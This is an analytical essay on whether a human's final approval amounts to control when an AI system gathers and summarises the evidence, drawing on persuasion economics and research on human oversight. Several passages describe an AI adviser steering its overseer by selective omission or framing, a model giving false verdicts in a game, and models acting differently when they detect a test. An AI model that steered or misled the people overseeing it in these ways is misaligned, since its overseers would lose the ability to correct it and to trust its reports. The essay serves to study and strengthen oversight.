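# Does the Final Human Say Amount to Control When an AI Supplies the Information?

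## The right to decide and the control of information

Many laws, military doctrines and company rules let an AI system take part in a serious decision only if a human makes the final choice. This requirement is meant to keep the decision under human control and to make someone answerable for it. It works best when the human can judge the case independently. But the AI that recommends an answer often also gathers, sorts and summarises the evidence, which makes it less clear whether the human's final choice achieves either aim.

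Suppose a transport official must approve or reject a new road after a public consultation. An AI system sorts the ten thousand letters received into themes and writes a four-page summary that recommends approval. The official has the final say and can reject the recommendation for any reason, but she reads only the summary. If sixty residents warned that the proposed junction floods every winter, and the system filed their letters under "other environmental comments", she will approve the road without hearing about the flooding. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur discusses the current enthusiasm in government for automating this kind of labelling. Benjosaur argues that picking out the main themes of a response is already a value judgement and loses information. Earlier choices like these set the scope of the "final decision".

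The official holds the decision right, which is the recognised power to make or veto a decision, regardless of what its holder knows. She is therefore the decider, and the AI system is her adviser, which supplies her evidence, summaries and recommendations.

An adviser with no decision right can still shape the outcome. It can select which facts to report, as with the flooding letters. It can frame them, since "70% of respondents raised no objection" and "30% objected" may describe the same letters. It can limit the options, offering "approve" and "reject" but not "approve with the junction moved 200 metres". It can also state falsehoods, such as that nobody mentioned flooding. A single letter would expose that falsehood, but an omission is much harder to catch, because every sentence in the summary may be true and the official would have to suspect a gap before looking for one. Economists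 isolate this case in a model called Bayesian persuasion, where the adviser commits to a reporting rule that the decider knows. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) describes the same influence in research teams that include AI, where whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives come up can shape a decision without any right of final approval.

Nobody in the ministry needs to intend any of this. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied the range of recommendations that a commercial language model can realistically produce once its vendor has trained it towards chosen values. Park gave several models 20 business scenarios, each with two options, and varied the pressures in each scenario to see whether the recommendation would change. Park also compared one open-weight model before and after the vendor's training, and found that the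 training made it substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave it legitimate reasons to do so. An organisation cannot widen the range that the vendor has set by rewriting its prompts.

### Formal and real authority

The standard economic account of this situation comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". For example, a company's shareholders have formal authority over the board, but the board may follow the executives, who may approve whatever the divisions propose.

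The model has a superior, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate. They face several possible projects that look identical at first. Each project would bring the superior some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as an easier job or a better career. For each of them, at least one project is bad enough that they would not pick blindly. Both then investigate, which takes effort. With probability E, the superior learns what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the subordinate, with probability e. The subordinate then proposes a project, and the superior chooses.

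If the superior has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite and has no need of the subordinate. If only the subordinate has learned them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.8 the probabilities are:

- The superior truly decides: E = 0.2, or 20% of the time.
- The subordinate truly decides: (1 − E) × e = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64%.
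- Nothing happens: (1 − E) × (1 − e) = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or 16%.

In the basic model, the superior approves the subordinate's favourite project in the 64% of cases because it always brings her some profit on average, while refusing brings none. How far his project falls short of her own favourite depends on how closely their interests agree. Let B be the profit from her own favourite and α the share of B that she can expect from his. Before the cost of her effort, her expected profit is EB + (1 − E)eαB, which is 0.776B if α is 0.9 and 0.264B if α is 0.1. Shared interests can therefore make her dependence on him nearly harmless, but the subordinate still settles 64% of cases whatever the value of α.

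They also weaken her reason to check. Her gain from learning the facts herself is (1 − αe)B, which with e = 0.8 is 0.92B for the poorly matched subordinate and 0.28B for the well-matched one. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with many subordinates or little time also approves more without checking. The subordinate, meanwhile, may prefer to keep her uninformed. He gains from making her investigation easier only if the share of his private benefit that he keeps when she chooses is greater than e. At e = 0.8, a subordinate who would keep 70% of his benefit does better by not helping her investigate.

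An AI that processes every letter and advises an official who has only an afternoon to spare would be a more extreme case than this example. With E = 0.05 and e = 0.95, the adviser settles about 90% of cases. The model needs some adjustment, because an AI system has no career to advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) keeps the economists' picture of delegation but replaces the subordinate's rival interests with dispositions that have drifted from what the human wanted, though the effect on the official can be much the same.

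### Meaningful human control

Lawyers and philosophers came to the problem through weapons. The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), in which the British campaign group Article 36 argued for a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under such control. The group later gave two premises for this demand (Article 36, 2016). The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Human approval of targets in the 2026 air campaign against Iran raises the second worry in practice. Negotiators at the UN now prefer the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as Wood (2026) notes, but the older term has spread to medicine,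 driverless cars and AI in general.

The group left open what "meaningful" requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts had been different, its behaviour would have been different too. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by the snow in the background, fails this test because it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. The "system" here includes the people and the interfaces, so the human's beliefs have to follow the facts as well. The official's beliefs do not, because she would believe the same things if nobody had written about flooding.

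Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept it but overrate the weapon.

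Neither condition requires the person with the final say to be in control. The relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators, and the understanding may be an engineer's. A consultation system could in principle meet both conditions even if the official who signs the approval controls very little.

### The hollowness objection and the main reply

The hollowness objection holds that a final human say is no real control when the AI determines the evidence behind it. Set out in steps:

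1. A decider controls a decision only if she can find out about facts that count against it and would then decide differently.
2. She can find out about those facts only through her adviser.
3. The adviser determines which of them reach her.
4. So whether she ever learns of a reason to refuse depends on the adviser.
5. Her right to refuse therefore gives her no real control.

This problem differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. A biased reviewer has the contrary evidence and neglects it. The official in the example could be alert and still approve the road. Training her to be more sceptical would help only if she had other information to check the AI's output against.

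Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims that will hold in some offices but not others. The step from 4 to 5 is more contentious. If the adviser reports everything that matters, the official's decisions respond to the facts, and one might say she has control as long as the reporting stays faithful. A defender of the objection would answer that she does not have control if the adviser can end it at will.

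The main reply is that a veto, legal responsibility and the power to dismiss the adviser are real powers, even when the person who holds them knows little. Aghion and Tirole themselves offer support for this in the case of the veto. An uninformed superior's authority is useless in their basic model, but they point out that this follows from the payoffs they chose. Suppose one of three plausible projects would lose money, and the superior cannot tell which but her subordinate can prove it. She can refuse every project until he rules out the losing one. He still chooses between the other two, but she has avoided the loss without investigating anything.

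The official could try this by refusing to sign until the summary quotes every letter that alleges a danger to life. She could check that each quoted letter is genuine, but not whether any had been left out. She would also have to think of the danger beforehand, and if the road is urgent, she may not be able to wait.

Legal responsibility gives the decider a motive to look harder and gives the public someone to question. Baum and colleagues argue that a person can be answerable for acts without controlling each one. In their example, a manager whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour must answer for a harmful one because she could have taken precautions earlier, by setting its rules and inspecting its record. Wood goes further and counts limits set before a weapon's launch as control, even if nobody can intervene afterwards, much as a person controls a room's temperature by setting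 a thermostat. Both arguments make it hard to insist that control must be exercised at the last moment, but they help less where the AI also supplies the information the human uses to set the rules and inspect the results. Zheng and colleagues warn that a human approver may be blamed for outcomes they could not meaningfully control, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) says that adding a human should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

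A vendor that can be dismissed has reason to keep its customers satisfied. But to use the power of dismissal well, the decider has to notice that the advice was bad, and she needs a replacement that does not share the fault. The reply therefore refutes the claim that an ill-informed decider has no power, but not the narrower worry that, although she can stop things and punish failures, she often cannot tell when to do either.

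Two proposals aim to give the official the informational independence she lacks, meaning the ability to learn what matters from sources that the AI adviser does not select or shape. One is raw-data access, which would let the decider inspect the underlying records, images or measurements as well as the AI's account of them. The official, for example, could open and search the ten thousand letters. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists the lack of such access among the conditions under which a human is present but oversees nothing, along with excessive speed and a workplace culture that rewards it.

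The other proposal is to add a second adviser, human or AI, whose interests, training or data differ from the first one's. The ministry might ask a residents' group to write its own summary, or run another vendor's system with instructions to argue against the road. Park recounts a precedent from the economics of organisations, in which rival advocates each present selective information but competition between them limits the selectivity.

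## A prosecutor and a judge: steering a verdict with honest evidence

The transport official has two handicaps. She does not know how the AI system chose which letters to mention, and she cannot be sure that it reports them truthfully. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) removed both handicaps and found that an adviser could still steer a rational decider. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts.

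### The prosecutor's investigation

The judge and the prosecutor both start from a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts. The prosecutor scores 1 for any conviction. He has no say in the verdict, but he designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

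His design is a signal policy, meaning a rule for what the adviser reports in each possible state of the world. The model also assumes commitment: he must follow the policy after learning the facts. The policy that gets him the most convictions has two possible reports:

- If the defendant is guilty, the report always points to guilt.
- If the defendant is innocent, the report points to guilt with probability 3/7 and to innocence with probability 4/7.

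Out of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty, and all 30 get a report of guilt. So do 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt after such a report is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That just reaches the judge's threshold, so she convicts all 60. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted | Innocent acquitted | Correct verdicts |
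|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 100 |

Convictions rise from 0% to 60%, although the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She is right 70% of the time, the same as she would be with no evidence, but she now convicts 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants instead of freeing 30 guilty ones.

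The result does not depend on how the judge breaks ties. If she needed a probability of guilt of 0.51, the prosecutor would clear a few more innocent defendants and still convict about 59% of defendants. He also does not need a test with an error rate of exactly 3/7. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies an adviser who runs many small tests in full view and chooses when to stop and ask for a decision. The outcome is the same if research costs nothing and the decider must answer immediately. The prosecutor would keep testing until the probability of guilt either reached 0.5, which happens 60% of the time, or fell towards zero.

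Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption for courts by citing *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. In laboratory experiments, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, found that people respond to commitment broadly as the theory predicts, though not everyone does. An adviser who cannot commit can gain at most what the model allows, and usually gains less. None of this settles whether anyone can bind a language model in this way.

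### Choosing a spread of beliefs

The investigation moves the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0 in 40% of cases and to 0.5 in the other 60%. Her average belief afterward is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as her prior. The two must match for any rational decider, because if she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality imposes no other constraint. Every spread of beliefs that averages to the prior can result from some investigation, so the adviser can pick the spread that serves him best.

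They solve this with a graph. The horizontal axis is the judge's belief in guilt, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's payoff, which is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. If he splits her belief between two points on the graph, his average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at her prior belief, 0.3. The best line runs from belief 0 and payoff 0 to belief 0.5 and payoff 1, which gives him 0.6. Concavification generalizes this step. His best average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never dips below the payoff graph. If the judge convicts at some threshold above the prior, his best conviction rate is the prior divided by the threshold.

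How much an adviser should reveal depends on the situation. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.6, the judge would convict without any evidence, so the prosecutor would investigate nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician can choose any policy on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lobbyist's favourite policy depends partly on the facts and partly on a fixed bias. The lobbyist does best to reveal everything if the facts carry more than half the weight, however extreme the bias, and nothing if they carry less than half. Partly informative evidence like the prosecutor's therefore suits an adviser who is trying to influence a yes-or-no decision and does not care what the truth is.

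### Welfare, accuracy and influence

The judge is never deceived, and she is never worse off for hearing the prosecutor, since she could ignore him. But as *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) states, her payoff is the same as if she had received no information. A complete investigation would have given her 30 more correct verdicts per 100, but she gets none of them, while the prosecutor gains 60 convictions.

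Her accuracy and her welfare coincide here only because she minds both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose she thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as freeing a guilty one. She then convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, and the prosecutor's best investigation yields about 33 convictions, of which about 3.3 are wrong. A reviewer who measured only her accuracy would report a large improvement, from 70% to 97%, but by her own standards she has gained nothing. The wrongful convictions, at nine times the weight, are exactly as bad as the 30 wrongful acquittals she would otherwise have made.

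If an investigator who wants acquittals replaces the prosecutor, he orders no tests, the original judge acquits everyone, and she is again right 70% of the time. So the same judge, with the same decision right and the same defendants, convicts either 60% or 0% of them depending on who designs the investigation. This is enough to support the hollowness objection, which is about who determines the outcome. A defender of the final say cannot answer it by pointing out that the evidence was honest or that the judge did no worse than before.

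But the example also counts against the strong form of the objection. If the prosecutor made the decision himself, he would convict all 100 defendants and be right 30% of the time. The judge's power to refuse saves 40 innocent people and forces the prosecutor to produce at least some evidence. Her final say guarantees her the payoff she could have had without any evidence, which is better than having no say at all.

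A weak source of her own would raise that minimum. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little extra information would help the judge after a report of guilt, because that report leaves her exactly undecided. Suppose she always receives an independent clue that is right 60% of the time and that the prosecutor cannot see in advance. The clue alone could never change her verdict, because it would raise her belief in guilt from 0.3 to at most 0.39. But the prosecutor must now design an investigation whose report of guilt raises her belief to 0.6, so that a clue pointing to innocence still leaves her at 0.5. Convictions fall to 50% and she is right 80% of the time. She gains because the prosecutor has to give her better evidence, even though the clue never directly changes a verdict.

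### An AI adviser and a string of facts

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies the model to a misaligned AI. The state of the world is a string of n bits. These could be the answers to n yes-or-no questions about a proposed road, with 1 for each answer that favours building it. The human guesses each bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point for each bit the human guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is correct. The AI sees the whole string and commits to a signal policy, which the human knows.

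Let R₀ be the number of bits the human would get right on average by guessing each bit's more likely value under the prior. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the AI follows a policy that is optimal for itself, the human's expected score is at most (n + R₀)/2. The AI's advice can therefore close at most half the gap between what she would score alone and a perfect score. Since she gets at least half the bits right on average by herself, her expected score with the AI is at most 3/2 of R₀.

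The proof compares the AI's expected score, R, with the human's, S. Let P be the expected number of bits that really are 1.

1. On any bit, the two scores add up to at most 1 if the truth is 0 and at most 2 if it is 1. So R + S ≤ n + P.
2. The AI can always use a simple trick. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the human both strings without saying which is real. Wherever they differ, the human is at 50-50 and, by the model's tie-breaking rule, guesses 1.
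3. Let M be the most the AI could score if it could treat each bit separately, which is the sum over all bits of 2p or 1, whichever is smaller, where p is the probability that the bit is 1. The trick earns the AI at least (M + P)/2, so its optimal policy earns at least as much.
4. Hence R ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2. Because R₀ = n + P − M, this equals (n + R₀)/2.

If the bits are independent of one another, the human gains nothing, because the AI can treat each bit as the prosecutor treats a defendant. For a bit with a 0.3 probability of being 1, it recommends guessing 1 whenever the bit is 1 and 3/7 of the time when the bit is 0. The prosecutor's case is the one-bit version. The judge could be right up to 85% of the time under the ceiling, but she stays at 70%. If the bits are close to independent, the human can gain only a little.

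The human can gain more when the bits are correlated, as a six-bit example by Yachbes and Tardos shows. She would get 3.1 bits right from the prior and gets 3.9 right with the AI's advice, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. Meanwhile, the AI induces her to guess 1 on five of the six bits on average, although only 2.9 of them really are 1. Her gain is a by-product of how the AI induces those guesses. For example, one of its messages narrows the possibilities to 100101 and 100110, which leaves her unsure about the last two bits, so she guesses 1 for both. But she also learns the first four bits for certain from that message, including two zeros that the AI would have preferred to hide.

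These results are upper limits on what the human gains. When several policies are equally good for the AI, the theorem assumes it chooses the one that is best for the human, but it may choose another. The tightest upper limit that holds for every prior is still unknown, but it lies between 39/31 and 3/2. The human is guaranteed only R₀, the score she could have had without the AI.

### A judge who can commit too

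So far the adviser has moved first, and the judge has made the best decision the evidence allowed. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it. They argue that economists had failed to separate two advantages the adviser has, knowing more and proposing first, and that much of its leverage comes from proposing first.

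Suppose the judge speaks first and announces that she will acquit unless the investigation settles the question completely. The prosecutor can then get 30 convictions from a complete investigation or none from any other, so he chooses the complete one, and she is right every time. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention this possibility in a footnote. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, prove a more general version, which they call the "shoot-the-agent" rule. A decider who knows what the adviser wants and what evidence it can supply can obtain the best evidence available by threatening to take the action the adviser likes least. This is the best reply to the hollowness objection, because it shows that the right to decide can give the decider bargaining power over the information she receives.

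Lin and colleagues tested the effect of moving first by having language models play repeated persuasion games. In twelve runs with OpenAI's o3, the same side always proposed, and it took 0.66 of a possible 0.67. When the two sides took turns, the side whose proposal went through averaged 0.49. Because the researchers told the models to be rational and self-interested, the results are better evidence about the logic of the game than about how officials behave.

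The threat works only if the prosecutor believes it. He could test it with an investigation that leaves the judge 90% sure of guilt. To carry out the threat, she would have to acquit, which would be right only one time in ten, when convicting would be right nine times in ten. If he expects her to give in, he can go back to the investigation that convicts 60% of defendants. She therefore needs a way to commit to the threat.

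A public promise is one candidate. In *Resisting Persuasion*, Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017) apply the prosecutor's numbers to a regulator who must decide whether to keep an industry's tax break. She promises beforehand to abolish it and will suffer a political penalty if she backs down. If the penalty is 0.8, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1, she keeps the tax break only if she is at least 90% sure that it is justified. The lobbyists have to supply much better evidence, and she is right 97% of the time. But she incurs the penalty in a third of all cases, so her average payoff is 0.967 − 0.8/3 = 0.70, exactly the same as without the promise. The published version (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2021) shows that no fixed penalty can make her better off, but an uncertain one can. For example, she might ask for a legal opinion that could expose her to a penalty for keeping the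 tax break. The 2017 version adds that even a small reward for keeping her promise would be enough to make her better off.

Standing rules can bind a decision-maker more easily, and Henry and Ottaviani trace how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acquired them. In the early twentieth century, drug companies decided when to bring a drug to market, and doctors could accept or refuse it but not demand more research. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, led to the agency gaining powers to ask for more evidence. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments in 1962 let it set standards before trials began. If research were free, a standard fixed in advance would produce full information and no wrong approvals or rejections. But trials are expensive, and a company that faces too strict a standard gives up early on drugs that might have worked. The agency then does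 best to commit to a more lenient standard than it would apply case by case, and if research is costly enough, society may be better off leaving the timing to the company. An AI system that can search ten thousand letters again in minutes is much closer to the case of free research, which favours the official.

A rule that only limits which investigations the adviser may run is less useful. *Delegated Information Provision* (Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser, 2026) assumes that the adviser can always blur the results of a permitted investigation, so it will blur any that are more informative than the version it prefers. The decider therefore gains nothing if the adviser knows her threshold, as the prosecutor does. If the adviser is unsure of her threshold, she can still gain by accepting vaguer evidence about middling cases in return for more precise evidence about the strongest ones.

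Sometimes a decider needs no binding promise. Che and colleagues study a version in which evidence takes time, neither side can commit, and the decider may keep waiting. When waiting is only a slight burden, the outcome can be almost anything from no persuasion to full disclosure, including the prosecutor's result. It depends on what the decider expects. If she expects more evidence, she waits for it, and the adviser has to supply it to get a decision. If she expects little, she decides at once, so the adviser makes a single weak attempt, which confirms her low expectation. Commitment also matters less if the adviser already holds hard proof. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) recounts Glazer and Rubinstein's finding that in such cases the best rule a listener could commit to is one she would follow anyway. Part of the reason is that she is suspicious of silence, since an adviser with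 good evidence wants to set itself apart from those with worse. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) cautions that this need not bring out the whole truth when the decider has only a few options, such as approving or rejecting.

The decider also has to know what to demand. Suppose the best forensic test available can clear innocent people for certain but can never make guilt more than 90% likely. A judge who insists on certainty will acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. If she demanded 90% instead, she would be right 97% of the time. Bergemann and colleagues therefore recommend a quota for deciders who know little about their adviser. The judge would announce that she will convict the 30 defendants in every 100 against whom the evidence is strongest. The prosecutor could no longer change the number of convictions, and if he cared at all about convicting the right people,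 he would do best to inform her fully. They suggest a quota could suit a generative AI whose training rewarded a style of output regardless of the facts. However, no court could adopt such a rule, and a quota is of little use to an official deciding on a single road.

"Acquit unless shown everything" also requires the judge to know when she has been shown everything, which she can tell because she knows the design of the investigation. The transport official reads only a summary and can't tell whether anything is missing, so the same threat would not protect her against an omission like the flooding letters.

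## A language model as adviser: can it be bound, and can its selection be known?

The judge could threaten the prosecutor because she knew the design of his investigation and could rely on him to report the result. Lin and colleagues divide this commitment assumption into three parts: the adviser chooses a signal policy before learning the facts, tells the decider honestly what that policy is, and then follows it. A language model in everyday use may satisfy only some of these parts.

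### Fixed, followed and known

A language model comes closer than most human advisers to having a fixed policy. After training, its weights (the numbers that determine its output) stay the same until the vendor changes them, and they fix the probability of each possible reply to any given input. A human prosecutor may see the evidence and decide to write a harsher report than he had planned. A frozen model can't change its policy in this way, because its weights settle how it will treat the flooding letters before anyone writes them.

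Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, nevertheless argue that Bayesian persuasion is the wrong model for such advisers, because a language model writes its advice after seeing the input and because it cannot commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. The first reason seems weak, since a frozen model's policy exists before the input does. The second is stronger, because the transport official uses a service whose vendor can replace the model without telling her. The company that built the consultation tool can also add instructions that she never sees, such as a request to keep summaries positive. Either company could do this after learning something about the road. A ministry could prevent it by running its own copy of an open-weight model and recording every instruction, but an official who uses a commercial tool has no such protection.

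A single sentence in a language model's instructions, hidden from the user, can change how truthful the model's reports are. In an experiment in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a language model played a search game that it could end by declaring a verdict. When the instructions didn't explain what counts as completing the game, the model gave false verdicts in 18 of 59 games. Adding one sentence that explained the rule, without appealing to honesty, reduced this to 0 of 58. Part of the drop came from the model declaring fewer verdicts, in 10 games instead of 43. The experiment tested one system on one game, so it can't show how common such effects are.

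Several vendors announce a policy by publishing rules for how their models should behave. These rules can be less precise than the prosecutor's policy, which consisted of two probabilities. A rule might require the model to mention anything important, for example, without settling whether sixty letters out of ten thousand are important. The vendor also trains the model to follow the rules but can't guarantee that it will.

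A vendor with millions of users has a reputation to protect, and *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) cites work in which reputation substitutes for commitment, at least approximately and under some conditions. But as with dismissal, users can only punish failures they discover. If the junction floods two winters later, residents will complain about the road, and perhaps nobody will connect the flooding to a four-page summary.

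Even if the ministry knows that its system recommends approval for 60% of roads and would notice any change in that figure, the vendor could change which roads get the recommendation. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies advisers who can make any change that leaves such overall figures intact. If the adviser gains most from approval in the cases where the decider gains least, its recommendations carry no information.

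Direct testing is more promising. An auditor can give the same model thousands of invented consultations, plant warnings of danger in half of them and count how often the summary mentions the danger. Nobody could do this with a human adviser. But the auditor has to score free text, which is easy to get wrong. Hasani Balyani and colleagues first used an automatic scoring method that read the first number in each message. The method recorded one model as dividing a scale into two parts, although most of the model's messages had correctly stated one of seven parts. The researchers found the error only by checking the raw messages. A model may also behave differently when an input looks like a test, in which case the auditor measures behavior that the official never encounters.

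Binding a language model is therefore easier than knowing what policy it follows. A ministry can freeze the model's weights and instructions, but the official won't learn from that alone what the model leaves out.

### The prosecutor without commitment

The prosecutor gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants when his policy is both binding and known. Suppose instead that he learns whether each defendant is guilty and then says whatever he likes, without proof, which economists call cheap talk. As Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, an adviser who cannot commit sends only the messages that serve it best given the facts it has seen. If any statement led the judge to convict, the prosecutor would make it about every defendant. A judge who understands this would learn nothing from the statement, so her belief in guilt would stay at 0.3 and she would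 acquit everyone.

Next, suppose the prosecutor holds a file that proves guilt or innocence. He can withhold it but not forge it, and the judge knows he has it. He shows the file whenever it proves guilt, so if he withholds it, she concludes the defendant is innocent. She convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a more general result about a salesman and a buyer, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. Suppose products have a provable quality from 1 to 10, all equally common, and buyers at first assume that a silent seller's product is average, or 5.5. Sellers with a quality of 6 or more then do better by proving it. The remaining silent sellers have qualities from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those at 4 and 5 prove theirs as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only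 the worst seller is silent, and buyers can then infer his quality too. Milgrom points out that it works only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Requiring provable evidence may not help the judge if she accepts vague statements. Suppose 30 of the 70 innocent defendants were born between Monday and Wednesday. The prosecutor proves only that each of them, and each of the 30 guilty defendants, "is guilty or was born between Monday and Wednesday". The judge can't tell the two groups apart, so she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts all 60. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* shows that when the decider has two options and the facts contain enough detail of this kind, the adviser can always reach the persuasion outcome this way. The judge can prevent this by treating any either-or statement as an admission of innocence, which would force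 the prosecutor to prove guilt outright.

Finally, suppose the prosecutor has only his word and the judge believes all of it. He calls everyone guilty, and she convicts all 100.

| Rules | Convictions | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding policy that the judge knows | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Mere talk, sceptical judge | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Provable file that the judge knows about, no vague statements | 30 | 0 | 100 |
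| Mere talk, trusting judge | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Without the power to commit, the prosecutor therefore loses all his convictions if the judge knows his bias, and gains another 40 if she doesn't. The same would hold for a biased AI adviser. A company's sales assistant may be harmless without binding rules if customers know what it is, because they discount what it tells them. A consultation tool that an official believes is neutral is more dangerous without binding rules than with them.

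The table also fits a prediction that Fréchette and colleagues tested in the laboratory. As the adviser's power to commit increases, less information should get through if messages are verifiable, and more if they are not. With full commitment, verifiability should make no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute part of the gap between theory and behaviour to advisers who gave too little weight to commitment. These advisers revealed more than predicted when their messages were verifiable and less when they were not. A summary that links each claim to a letter the official can open may therefore help more than the theory implies.

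### An adviser that is bound some of the time

Real deciders are rarely as sceptical or as trusting as the two judges in the table. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models an adviser who announces a reporting policy, but whose report follows it only with some probability. Otherwise the adviser says what it likes, and the decider can't tell which has happened. Someone advised by a tested model that may be running with hidden instructions is in a similar position.

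Let ρ be the probability that the prosecutor's report follows his announced policy. When he is free, he always reports guilt. So even if the announced policy is perfectly truthful, a share 1 − ρ of the 70 innocent defendants get a report of guilt. The judge convicts only if these are no more numerous than the 30 guilty ones:

0.7 × (1 − ρ) ≤ 0.3, or ρ ≥ 4/7.

Above 4/7, or about 57%, the prosecutor still gets 60 convictions by announcing a more truthful policy to make up for his interference. Just below 4/7, he gets none. Lipnowski and colleagues show that sudden collapses like this are possible wherever an adviser can gain from persuasion.

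The same arithmetic applies to a judge who is unsure what kind of adviser she has. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that he always tells the truth and a 40% chance that he calls everyone guilty. After a report of guilt, her belief that the defendant is guilty is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 0.52, so she convicts. If he in fact calls everyone guilty, she convicts all 100 defendants, even though she isn't gullible and only somewhat overestimates him.

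A decider can sometimes gain when an adviser is less credible. In an example by Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a central bank report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can invest 0, 1 or 2 units. If the bank always resists political pressure, the leader can design a vague report that produces an average investment of 1.5 units but leaves the firm no better off than it would be without a report. If the bank resists only two-thirds of the time, a vague report no longer persuades the firm to invest 2 units, so the leader has to commission a fully truthful one. Average investment falls to 4/3 units, while the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If the bank resists any less often, even a truthful report can't persuade the firm to invest 2 units, and the firm just invests 1.

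Testing might tell the decider how far to trust such an adviser. In *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, Zhang and Li (2026) suppose that a trusted certifier runs the adviser on a number of cases and publishes each recommendation together with the truth. The same adviser then handles a new case that nobody certifies. The records show how often each recommendation goes with each state of the world, but they may not show why. Suppose the adviser is a prosecutor, the decider is a judge, and 3/7 of innocent defendants get a report of guilt. The prosecutor may always follow a lax policy, or he may have a truthful policy that binds him only 4/7 of the time and otherwise report guilt. The judge doesn't need to know which, because her best response depends only on the overall rates. Zhang and Li prove that if the record passes a test of whether following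 the adviser is worthwhile, following it is rational, and the adviser has no reason to depart from the expected pattern.

The number of cases needed to judge an adviser depends on what the decider already knows. In one illustration, the adviser is equally likely to be a good type that is right 85% of the time or a bad type that is right 35% of the time. A single correct recommendation raises the probability of the good type to 71%, which is enough to pass, but only because the decider knows that there are two types and exactly how accurate each is. Without this knowledge, a formula from Zhang and Li implies that about 330 cases would be enough to judge the good type correctly with 95% confidence in the same setting.

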